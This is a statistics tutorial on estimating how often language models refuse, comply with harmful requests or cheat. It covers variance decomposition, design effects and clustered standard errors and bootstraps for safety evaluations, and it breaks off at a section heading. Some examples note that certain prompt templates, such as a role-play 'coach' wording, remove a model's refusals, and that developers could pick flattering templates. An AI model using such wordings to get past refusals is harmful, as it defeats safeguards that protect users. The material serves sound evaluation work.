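# Estimating how often AI models refuse, comply or misbehave from many prompts: sampling designs and sources of variance

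## Behavior rates and the two sources of variance

A behavior rate is the share of a language model's responses, over a stated population of prompts, that show a given behavior, such as refusing a request, complying with a harmful one or cheating on a coding task. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and outside testers use them to compare models. Each rate is estimated from a limited number of responses, and the estimate varies for two reasons. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, so the estimate depends on which prompts the tester wrote. It may also refuse a prompt on one try and answer the same prompt on another, because language models normally pick each word partly at random.

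Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model complies with harmful requests. She collects ten requests (such as writing a phishing email or explaining how to get into someone else's car), words each one five ways, and sends each of the 50 prompts to the model four times. A judge, usually another language model, labels each of the 200 responses as compliant or not. If 40 are labeled compliant, she estimates a compliance rate of 20%.

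Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a much larger test of this kind, though without the rewordings. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A language model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels across the 20 tries. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

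A rate also needs a stated unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. In four cases the model produced something more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640. Everything below concerns the rate per response, averaged over prompts.

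### The two-stage model

The usual way to separate the two sources of variance is to treat a test as two successive random draws. The tester first draws k prompts from a population of prompts. Prompt i has its own behavior probability p_i, the long-run share of responses to it that show the behavior. Across the population, these probabilities have mean μ, which is the behavior rate the tester wants to estimate, and variance σ_b², the prompt-level variance (b for "between"). The model then answers each prompt m times, and each answer independently shows the behavior with probability p_i. This yes-or-no outcome has variance p_i(1−p_i), and the average of that variance over prompts is the sample-level variance, σ_w² (w for "within"). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same split for benchmark scores in general, writing each score as a mean for the question plus noise.

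The variance of the estimated rate follows quickly. For one given prompt, the observed share p̂_i scatters around p_i with variance p_i(1−p_i)/m, since averaging m independent flips divides the variance of one flip by m. If the prompt is itself a random draw, the law of total variance applies: the variance of p̂_i equals the variance of its expected value plus the average of its variance at a given prompt, or σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Averaging over k independent prompts divides the whole by k:

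Var(estimate) = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

The number of samples per prompt, m, appears only in the sample-level term, so increasing m reduces the variance from randomness in the model's responses but not the variance from the choice of prompts.

The model assumes that the judge labels every response correctly. No judge always does, and correcting for its errors is a separate step. The model also assumes that p_i stays constant while the tester samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this on a small Llama model that had answered 500 math problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions almost exactly as much as it would if the answers were coin flips; the leftover correlation was about 0.0007. A coin with a fixed bias therefore seems a good description, at least while the AI model and its settings stay the same. The assumption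 that prompts are independent draws is less safe, and the tester's ten requests in five wordings already violate it.

### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

For yes-or-no labels the two variances have a fixed sum. Writing E for the average over prompts, σ_b² is E[p²] − μ² and σ_w² is μ − E[p²], so together they make μ(1−μ), the variance of a single response to a randomly drawn prompt. The intraclass correlation is the share of this total that lies between prompts:

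ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = σ_b² / [μ(1−μ)]

ρ is also the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt, which is why it is called a correlation. At ρ = 0, every prompt has the same behavior probability, so the choice of prompts does not matter. At ρ = 1, the model always shows the behavior on some prompts and never on the others, so sampling a prompt again adds no information.

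In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators report ρ next to accuracy for AI agents, because a high ρ is a sign that an agent behaves consistently when it gets the same query again. But when the goal is to estimate an average over prompts, a high ρ also means that repeating a prompt adds little information.

Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

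Var(estimate) = μ(1−μ)/(km) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The first factor is the textbook variance for km independent responses. The bracket is the design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced to survey sampling in 1965. Pollsters had the same problem, since people in one household tend to resemble each other and pollsters learn less from interviewing five of them than from interviewing one person in each of five households. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, km/[1 + (m−1)ρ], which is the number of independent responses that would be equally precise.

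Even a small ρ substantially reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. With 25 prompts from each paraphrase family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, so a single prompt is never worth more than 1/ρ independent responses. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 from public logs of two Llama models answering each problem in a math set 10,000 times. At those values, 10,000 answers to one problem are worth about two independent answers for estimating the benchmark average.

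### Two hundred responses, spent three ways

Suppose the true compliance rate is μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. Then μ(1−μ) is 0.16, and σ_b² and σ_w² are 0.08 each. These numbers would fit a population in which the model always refuses two thirds of the prompts and complies 60% of the time on each of the rest. The standard error in the table is the square root of the variance, roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true rate.

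| Prompts × samples | Prompt-level part | Sample-level part | Standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 1 | 200 |
| 20 × 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.066 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 1 × 200 | 0.0800 | 0.0004 | 0.28 | 100.5 | 2 |

The naive formula for the standard error, the square root of p̂(1−p̂)/n, uses only the observed rate p̂ and the total number of responses n. At an observed rate of 20%, it gives 0.028 for 200 responses, however they are divided among prompts. That is right for 200 prompts with one sample each, but it is less than half the correct value for 20 prompts with ten samples each. In the second case, the tester would report a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%, when the correct interval is about 7% to 33%.

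If she tests only one prompt, she sees a compliance rate of 0% if the model always refuses that prompt, or about 60% if the model complies with it 60% of the time. Neither result is close to the population rate of 20%. The naive standard error, which is 0 in the first case and about 0.035 in the second, is correct for the prompt she tested but doesn't measure how far her estimate may be from the population rate.

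Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this arithmetic on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template produces many variants. The templates are therefore the clusters. Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one variant from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates.

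The simple design effect, with a ρ of 0.74 estimated on other questions, predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.77, but on held-out questions the actual factor was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited pool of templates. When a test uses 30 of the 40 templates available at some difficulty level, its result depends little on which ones are drawn, so the spread of the 100-template test was smaller than the formula assumes. Once Qiu added the standard survey correction for finite pools, the prediction was 3.49.

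The value of ρ depends on how responses are grouped. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that repositories accounted for a median of only 3% of the variance in outcomes. The formula fits whenever some grouping explains variance, so a good fit does not show why responses resemble each other.

### Telling the two variances apart

The variance of the observed rates overestimates σ_b² on average, because each rate also contains sampling noise. Its expected value is σ_b² + σ_w²/m. In the example, where the true prompt-level variance is 0.08, the expected value is about 0.088 with ten samples per prompt, 0.12 with two, and 0.16 with one, which is twice the true variance. To correct for this, the tester can estimate the noise for each prompt as p̂_i(1−p̂_i)/(m−1), average that over prompts, and subtract it from the observed variance of the p̂_i.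 With one sample per prompt, the noise estimate is zero divided by zero, so the two sources of variance can't be separated.

This limits what published work on sensitivity to wording can claim. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, padding and paraphrases, and attributed up to half of a model's variance in correctness to such changes. They ran each altered question only once, so, as they acknowledge, their figure is an upper limit that includes any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. That variation can be substantial. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in one creative score, fluency, to repeated sampling and only 4% to prompts. With one response per prompt, an experimenter could easily have attributed much of that 34% to the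 prompts.

### Temperature 0

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, so repeated samples of a prompt should be identical. This more or less removes the coin-flip noise, but the prompts still differ from one another, so another set of prompts would give a different rate. Every p_i is now either 0 or 1, so in the formula σ_w² is zero, ρ is 1, and σ_b² equals the total variance, μ(1−μ).

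*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The random choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of 5 questions, so the two-question lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better, even though rerunning the test would give exactly the same scores.

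Lowering the temperature can make an estimate less precise. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature, so their variance across prompts is 1/12. At temperature 0, each probability moves to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and the variance triples to 1/4. Taking more samples per prompt would have averaged away the random variation in answers at normal temperature, but it can't reduce the variance between prompts.

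Setting the temperature to 0 may also shift the rate itself. In the compliance example, the model would always comply with the third of prompts that had a 60% chance of compliance, raising the measured rate from 20% to 33%. (This assumes that the most probable response shows the more common behavior, which is a safe assumption for one-word answers but less safe for long ones.) With 20 prompts, the standard error would be 0.105, compared with 0.066 for ten samples per prompt at the original temperature. Miller advises leaving the temperature unchanged unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 0.

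Even at temperature 0, responses are not quite deterministic in practice. Larsen found that the label still changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent and probably also because of rounding on the graphics processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or version of processors can change a model's responses, and that in reasoning models a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

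### Nested and crossed designs

The tester's 50 prompts are not 50 independent draws, because five of them ask for the same phishing email. How to handle this depends on how she wrote the wordings. If she reworded each request five times, the wordings are nested in the requests, because each wording belongs to only one request. If she wrote five templates, such as a bare question and a plea from a novelist, and put all ten requests into each, the templates and requests are crossed.

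Both layouts produce 50 prompts and 200 responses, but the variances differ. Suppose that of the prompt-level variance of 0.08, requests account for 0.06 and wordings for 0.02. Then

nested: 0.06/10 + 0.02/50 + 0.08/200 = 0.0068, a standard error of 0.082

crossed: 0.06/10 + 0.02/5 + 0.08/200 = 0.0104, a standard error of 0.102

Fifty independent prompts would have given 0.045. The crossed design does worst because a template that lowers the model's guard does so for all ten requests at once, and there are only five templates over which such luck can average out. (If a template works only on particular requests, that part of its effect is an interaction, and it divides by 50 as in the nested case.)

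In return, crossing lets the tester see each template's effect. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will produce fallacious arguments, puts the same claims into each of 15 templates. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 96.5% of direct requests for a personal attack and none made through a "coach" template. It refused 1.5% of direct requests for a red herring. The gap between the two kinds of direct request is not an effect of wording, because the content requested is different. For this reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, content and answer format constant. It treats items, prompt variants and repeats as separate random components.

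Which terms belong in the sum depends on what the rate should cover. If the tester cares only about these ten requests, 0.06/10 drops out. If she also cares only about her five templates, only 0.08/200 remains, and the standard error falls to 0.02. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, makes this distinction for questions. "Benchmark accuracy" covers the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" covers the wider population of similar questions and has wider intervals. Evaluators can also generalize over one source of variance but not another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, computes its intervals by resampling the test's short scenarios and deliberately leaves out variance from rewording.

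Some researchers treat a prompt's wording as part of the measuring instrument, which a tester should fix and report. Others treat it as one draw from a population of wordings the tester could equally well have used, but they disagree about whether to correct the standard error for clustering, model the population of prompts, spread a few responses over many templates, or estimate every source of variance separately.

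## The case for one fixed prompt

The simplest way to handle wording is to choose one template, put every request into it, and send the same prompts to every model. Many benchmarks do this, with good reason.

One reason to fix the prompt is that it makes rates easier to compare. If a tester's template makes every model five points more compliant than an average wording would, each rate is five points too high, but the error cancels when she subtracts one model's rate from another's, or last year's rate from this year's. If every tester writes her own wording, readers can't tell whether a gap between two published rates comes from the models or the wordings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

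Fixing the template in advance also stops a developer from choosing a flattering one afterward. *ProSA* (2024), a study of how sensitive models are to prompts, acknowledges that its findings could help people produce cherry-picked evaluation reports. In the crossed example above, templates accounted for 0.02 of the variance, which means that compliance rates differ between templates with a standard deviation of 14 points. A developer who privately tried five templates and published only the lowest rate would typically report somewhere around 5% for a model whose average is 20%. (A public template has a weakness of its own, since developers may train on it, deliberately or not. NIST has started a program that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.)

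A single template also leaves more of the budget for requests. With 200 responses, the tester can send 200 requests in one template or 40 requests in each of five. With the variances used earlier, the standard error is 0.026 for the rate in the single template and 0.044 for the average over the five.

Sometimes the fixed wording is also the only one that matters. A company whose software always puts customers' messages into the same template needs to know the behavior rate in that template, and it would learn little from testing 50 others.

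### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalizes the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions).

The average test score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the two have different confidence intervals. An interval describes how much the estimate would vary if the test were repeated. The interval for benchmark accuracy includes only sample-level variance because the repeated test would use the same questions, while the interval for generalized accuracy also includes prompt-level variance because the questions would be new. In the earlier test of 20 prompts with ten samples each, restricting the claim to those 20 prompts lowers the standard error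 from 0.066 to 0.020.

Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Running more trials per question narrowed the generalized intervals. A mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw, narrowed them further but required extra assumptions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case one model is better on these questions, but the test can't establish that it would be better on another set.

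How much the two intervals differ depends on the task. The models NIST examined averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They answered each penguin question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one penguin question to another. This is expected, because the variance within questions and the variance between questions have a fixed sum when the average is the same. The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy therefore matters more for "Penguins in a Table".

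The distinction also applies to behavior rates, but a prompt has two parts, the request and its wording, and a tester can separately treat each as fixed or random. The case for one prompt is strongest when she generalizes over requests and holds the wording constant. She is then claiming that the model complies with about 20% of requests of this kind when they come in this template, and variation across other templates doesn't affect that claim.

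### Is sensitivity to wording an artifact of scoring?

A defender of the fixed prompt can also argue that wording matters less than people think. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. The study compared two ways of scoring. The rigid way used the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, or matched the text of its response against a reference answer. On one reading benchmark, text matching gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". The other way was to ask a language model whether the response and the reference meant the same thing.

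Rigid scoring caused much of the variation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy with rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how well they agree on the models' order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a math benchmark whose rigid scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either method. The judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama 2 from 14 points to 2, so the low variation is not only due to newer models being more robust.

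Some sensitivity remained with the better scoring. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions (48% on GPQA-Diamond) the template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Rewording a prompt can also change the average when there is little doubt about how to score the answers. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appears in a list of 15 words. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when the list came first, with 500 trials of each. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the gap may be different in newer ones.

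Scoring errors can also distort measured refusal rates. A scorer that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss refusals in other words, so if a template changes how the model phrases its refusals, the measured rate will move even though the true rate hasn't. A good judge fixes that problem, but a template can also change the behavior itself. Whether a model should refuse depends partly on who seems to be asking and why, and many rewordings change that, whereas the right answer to a science question is the same in every template. The "coach" template in *DeflectBench*, for instance, ended Claude's refusals of personal attacks altogether, which would be hard to attribute to the scorer. Hua and colleagues measured only accuracy, and their templates changed how a question was presented rather than its apparent purpose. Their results are a good reason to check the scorer before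 blaming the wording, but weak evidence that refusal rates are stable.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The main objection to a fixed wording is much older than language models. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticized researchers who tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if only the levels tested matter, and random if those levels represent a larger population. These researchers analyzed their words as a fixed factor but drew conclusions that required treating them as a random one.

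Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both results are right for the words tested and would probably replicate with new participants, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

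Something similar happened in research on child witnesses, where some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that they believed children more. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl attribute the conflicting results to studies using only one or two people to represent each age. When Wells and two colleagues had 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults testify, credibility varied far more within the age groups than between them. The earlier studies had mostly compared one particular child with one particular adult. Wells and Windschitl argue that with a single example per category, the functional sample size is one, however many people take part.

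A tester makes this mistake if she compares direct requests with role-play requests but uses only one role-play template. If compliance goes up, she can't tell whether role-play in general caused the increase or just that template. Comparing two models on the same template is safer. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments that use the same stimulus in every condition, because the stimulus then can't explain a difference between the conditions. But the difference may still be specific to that stimulus.

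There is some evidence of this for language models. The paper that introduced the GSM-Symbolic math problems reported that models did worse on altered versions of school problems than on the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open models and allowed for differences between questions. Only eight showed a significant change in the original prompt format, and for five of those eight the change was not significant in any of four other formats. Losing significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared, and two of the four other formats asked for Python code, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Still, a general claim about how well models reason shouldn't rest on one format.

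Collecting more responses to one prompt doesn't reduce the difference between wordings. In the mango test, 500 trials give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points around 61.2%. With 50,000 trials the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but the other wording's result of 88.6% would still be 27.4 points higher. Ball and colleagues therefore call the usual margin of error a lower bound.

The overconfidence can get worse as the sample grows. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) simulated brain-imaging experiments in which responses differed moderately between stimuli. Accounting for those differences reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. For a language model, repeated responses correspond to participants and wordings to stimuli, so the larger reduction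 corresponds to collecting many responses to a few wordings.

Treating wordings as random can also make tests too conservative. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), found by simulation that ignoring differences between items can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. But tests that corrected for those differences were very conservative when items differed little. If wording barely affects some behavior, a tester who insists on the correction will miss real differences between models.

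Psychologists disagree about whether stimuli should represent a population. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) prefers stimuli that rule out rival explanations, and thinks five to ten are often more than enough if the researcher shows the result for each. He reanalyzed a study in which people chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive pose barely changed how often people chose Black partners (23% against 22%), but the effect was significant for about half of the individual partners. This is a good argument against reporting only an average over wordings, but it doesn't support testing just one wording.

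### What one wording can show

Suppose the tester sends 200 requests in one template and collects one response to each. The variances are the same as earlier, with 0.06 between requests, 0.02 between templates and 0.08 between repeated responses. Her standard error depends on what she wants to claim.

| The rate describes | Variance that counts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 requests in this template | 0.08/200 | 0.020 |
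| Similar requests in this template | (0.06 + 0.08)/200 | 0.026 |
| Similar requests in similar templates | (0.06 + 0.08)/200 + 0.02 | 0.144 |

For the second claim, she can use the naive formula, because each request appears only once. She can also safely use the resulting interval for the first claim, though it is wider than necessary, and she would need repeated responses to each prompt to narrow it. She can't compute an interval for the third claim, because one template gives no information about how much templates differ. Even with unlimited requests and responses, the standard error for that claim would be 0.141, the square root of 0.02.

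A researcher who uses a single template can show that one model complies more often than another, or than its own predecessor, in that template. To say that the first model is more compliant in general, she needs evidence that the difference holds in other wordings.

One wording is enough to show that a behavior is possible. If a model explains how to break into a car in response to one template, someone can get those instructions out of it, whatever it does with the other templates. But if the model refuses in one template, someone may still be able to get the instructions with a different wording.

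## Treating prompts as clusters: clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

To make a claim about prompts in general, a tester has to send many of them and analyze responses that are grouped by prompt. One approach, borrowed from survey sampling and economics, is to treat each prompt as a cluster drawn from a population of prompts and keep its responses together throughout the analysis. The tester assumes very little except that the clusters are independent. The probability of the behavior can vary across prompts in any way, even with most prompts at 0% and a few at 100%, and responses within a cluster can be correlated in any pattern.

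Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the first full statement of this approach for language models in November 2024, recommending clustered standard errors whenever questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, an Anthropic model's score had a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and a naive one of 0.44, so the naive formula overstated the effective sample size by a factor of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

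The closest case to a set of paraphrases is MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points and the naive standard error was 0.86, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

Testers no longer need to program these methods themselves. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, includes clustered standard errors as a built-in option (UK AISI, *Scoring Metrics*). *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that computes confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters.

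### The clustered standard error

Suppose the tester has n responses. She labels each compliant response 1 and every other response 0, and writes u for the difference between a response's label and the overall rate. The variance of an average is the sum of the variances of all the responses and the covariances of all pairs of responses, divided by n². She can estimate a response's variance by u², and the covariance of two responses by the product of their u's. The naive formula uses only the variances. The clustered formula adds the pairs that belong to the same prompt:

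Var(estimate) = (1/n²) × [Σ u² + Σ u·u′]

Here Σ u² runs over all responses, and Σ u·u′ runs over all ordered pairs of distinct responses to the same prompt. If responses to the same prompt tend to agree, their u's usually have the same sign, so the products are mostly positive and the variance goes up. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the variance is close to the naive one.

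The tester leaves out pairs from different prompts because she assumes that prompts are independent. She couldn't check that assumption by adding those pairs to the formula. The u's always add up to zero, so summing over every pair would always give a variance of zero.

The quickest way to compute the bracket is to add up the u's within each prompt, square each total, and add the squares. For example, if four prompts have five samples each, and 0, 0, 1 and 5 of those samples are compliant, respectively, the overall rate is 6/20, or 0.30. Each compliant response then has a u of 0.7, and every other response has a u of −0.3.

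| Prompt | Compliant responses | Total of the u's | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 of 5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 1 of 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The squares add up to 17, so dividing by 20² gives a variance of 0.0425, or a standard error of about 0.21. The naive part of that variance is 0.0105, which alone would give a standard error of about 0.10. The other 0.032 comes from the cross-products, mostly from prompt D, where all five responses are far above the average.

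With few clusters this estimate is too low, because the tester measures deviations from her own sample's average, which is closer to her prompts' results than the true rate is. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives the usual correction, which for an average multiplies the variance by k/(k−1), where k is the number of clusters. Here the factor is 4/3 and the standard error rises to 0.24.

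When every prompt has the same number of samples, the corrected figure is the standard deviation of the prompts' observed rates (0, 0, 0.2 and 1) divided by the square root of k. The tester doesn't have to separate prompt-level from sample-level variance to get a standard error, because the spread of the observed rates contains both, in the same proportions as the variance of the estimate.

For a 95% interval, Inspect multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. With four clusters that value is 3.18 rather than 1.96, and the interval runs from 0 to 1. Four prompts are too few, and the method can still fail with more prompts if the number of clusters is small.

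A mixed model usually gives similar answers, but it has to assume the same correlation within every cluster. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated yes-or-no scores and found that when the clustering was weak, the mixed model also sometimes estimated the variance between clusters as zero, which amounts to ignoring the clusters. In simulated tests with stronger clustering, the clustered formula gave standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones.

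### The cluster bootstrap

A tester can get the same uncertainty without a formula by simulating what would have happened with other prompts. Since she has only the prompts she tested, she draws from those:

1. Draw k prompts at random from the k tested, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each prompt drawn, and count them again each time the prompt comes up.
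3. Compute the rate over these responses.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the ends of a 95% interval.

One draw from the four prompts might be B, D, D and C. The counts are 0, 5, 5 and 1, for a rate of 11/20, or 0.55. About a third of draws miss prompt D, and in those the rate is never above 0.20. Over many draws, the standard deviation of the rates is 0.21, the same as the clustered standard error without the small-sample factor. The percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.75.

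*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) follows this procedure with 100 prompts, 100 responses to each and 2,000 repetitions. Resampling the 10,000 responses individually would have wrongly treated them as independent.

A hierarchical bootstrap resamples prompts, then resamples the responses within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes it as more conservative than resampling prompts alone. The observed rates already contain noise from sampling responses, and resampling within each prompt adds more. In the example, the difference is tiny because only prompt C gave mixed responses.

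Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, because the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple formula. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four models by how well their research proposals did in pairwise contests, with six contests for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets rather than single contests made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

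### Choosing the cluster

So far each prompt has been its own cluster. If the tester rewords each of ten requests five times, she should cluster by request instead. With the variances used earlier for the nested design, clustering by prompt would give a standard error of about 0.045 when the true one is 0.082. Likewise, if a language model generates a family of paraphrases from one seed prompt, the whole family is one cluster.

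Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data or assigned the treatments, and that correlation within groups isn't a sufficient reason. Sampling justifies clustering when the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. A tester who used five prompt templates and wants to generalize to others should therefore cluster by template. If her claim covers only those five, no templates are missing, so this reason for clustering doesn't apply.

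Suppose she compares direct prompts with role-play prompts by putting requests into three templates of each type. Every response from a given template then falls on the same side of the comparison. MacKinnon and colleagues advise never clustering more finely than the level of assignment, which here is the template. With only six clusters, she will have trouble showing any difference, and adding a thousand requests to the same templates wouldn't fix that.

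When the right level of clustering is unclear, two rules of thumb are to use the largest clusters feasible, or to try each level and keep the one with the largest standard error. Clusters that are too small produce too many false positives, and the problem gets worse as the researcher adds data to the same number of clusters. Overly large clusters mainly make the intervals wider than necessary, though they can also produce false positives when there are few of them.

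Testers often face this trade-off because they have many requests but few templates. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how a model's preference between two names changes during training, resamples templates first and then items within each template. Because its experiments have only three or four template groups, it also reports intervals clustered by item and treats neither set of intervals as the sole estimate of uncertainty. Reporting both seems sensible, since a reader who sees only the narrower interval can't tell how much the result depends on so few templates.

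*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) clusters by item, keeping together all 84 responses to each of 20 items, including those to both paraphrases. For one effect on refusals, the p-value was 0.050 with the standard formula and 0.062 with the bootstrap. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

A low intraclass correlation isn't a reason to ignore clustering, because even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biology prompts, clusters its standard errors by prompt even though the prompt accounted for only about 2.2% of the variance in outcomes.

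For some claims, the relevant cluster is the model rather than the prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models on political requests and found that the overall gap in refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. Anyone generalizing from this sample to Chinese and American developers has at most ten clusters, however many prompts each model answers. The paper's stronger evidence comes from comparing the same model's responses to requests that differ only in the country. The Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China.

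### Two-way clustering

When requests and templates are crossed, clustering by request alone leaves out the correlation between prompts that share a template. Two-way clustering includes every pair of responses that share a request, a template or both. In the method MacKinnon and colleagues describe, the tester adds the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by template, then subtracts the variance clustered by prompt. Without the subtraction, pairs of responses to the same prompt would count twice, because they share both a request and a template.

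For the ten requests in five templates, the earlier variances give

0.0068 (request) + 0.0056 (template) − 0.0020 (prompt) = 0.0104

This is the crossed variance calculated earlier, with a standard error of 0.102. Clustering only by request would have given about 0.08.

Those are the true variances, and estimates from data tend to be lower. Even with the small-sample factors, the estimate would average about 0.009 in this design, because the tester measures deviations from an average that the five templates have already shifted. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) warns that the standard two-way estimate, unlike the one-way estimate, isn't conservative and can be negative. MacKinnon and colleagues note that researchers can avoid negative values by leaving out the subtraction, which is valid in large samples under some assumptions. In this example, the estimate would then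 average 0.0108, slightly above the true value.

The corresponding bootstrap draws requests and templates separately and keeps the prompts that combine a drawn request with a drawn template. If a request is drawn twice and a template three times, all the responses to that prompt count six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this rule for people and words. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, but shows that this method overstates the variance only mildly in large tables. A bootstrap that draws individual responses can severely understate the variance.

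If the tester wants to generalize over requests but not templates, one-way clustering by request is enough, for the reason Abadie and colleagues give.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

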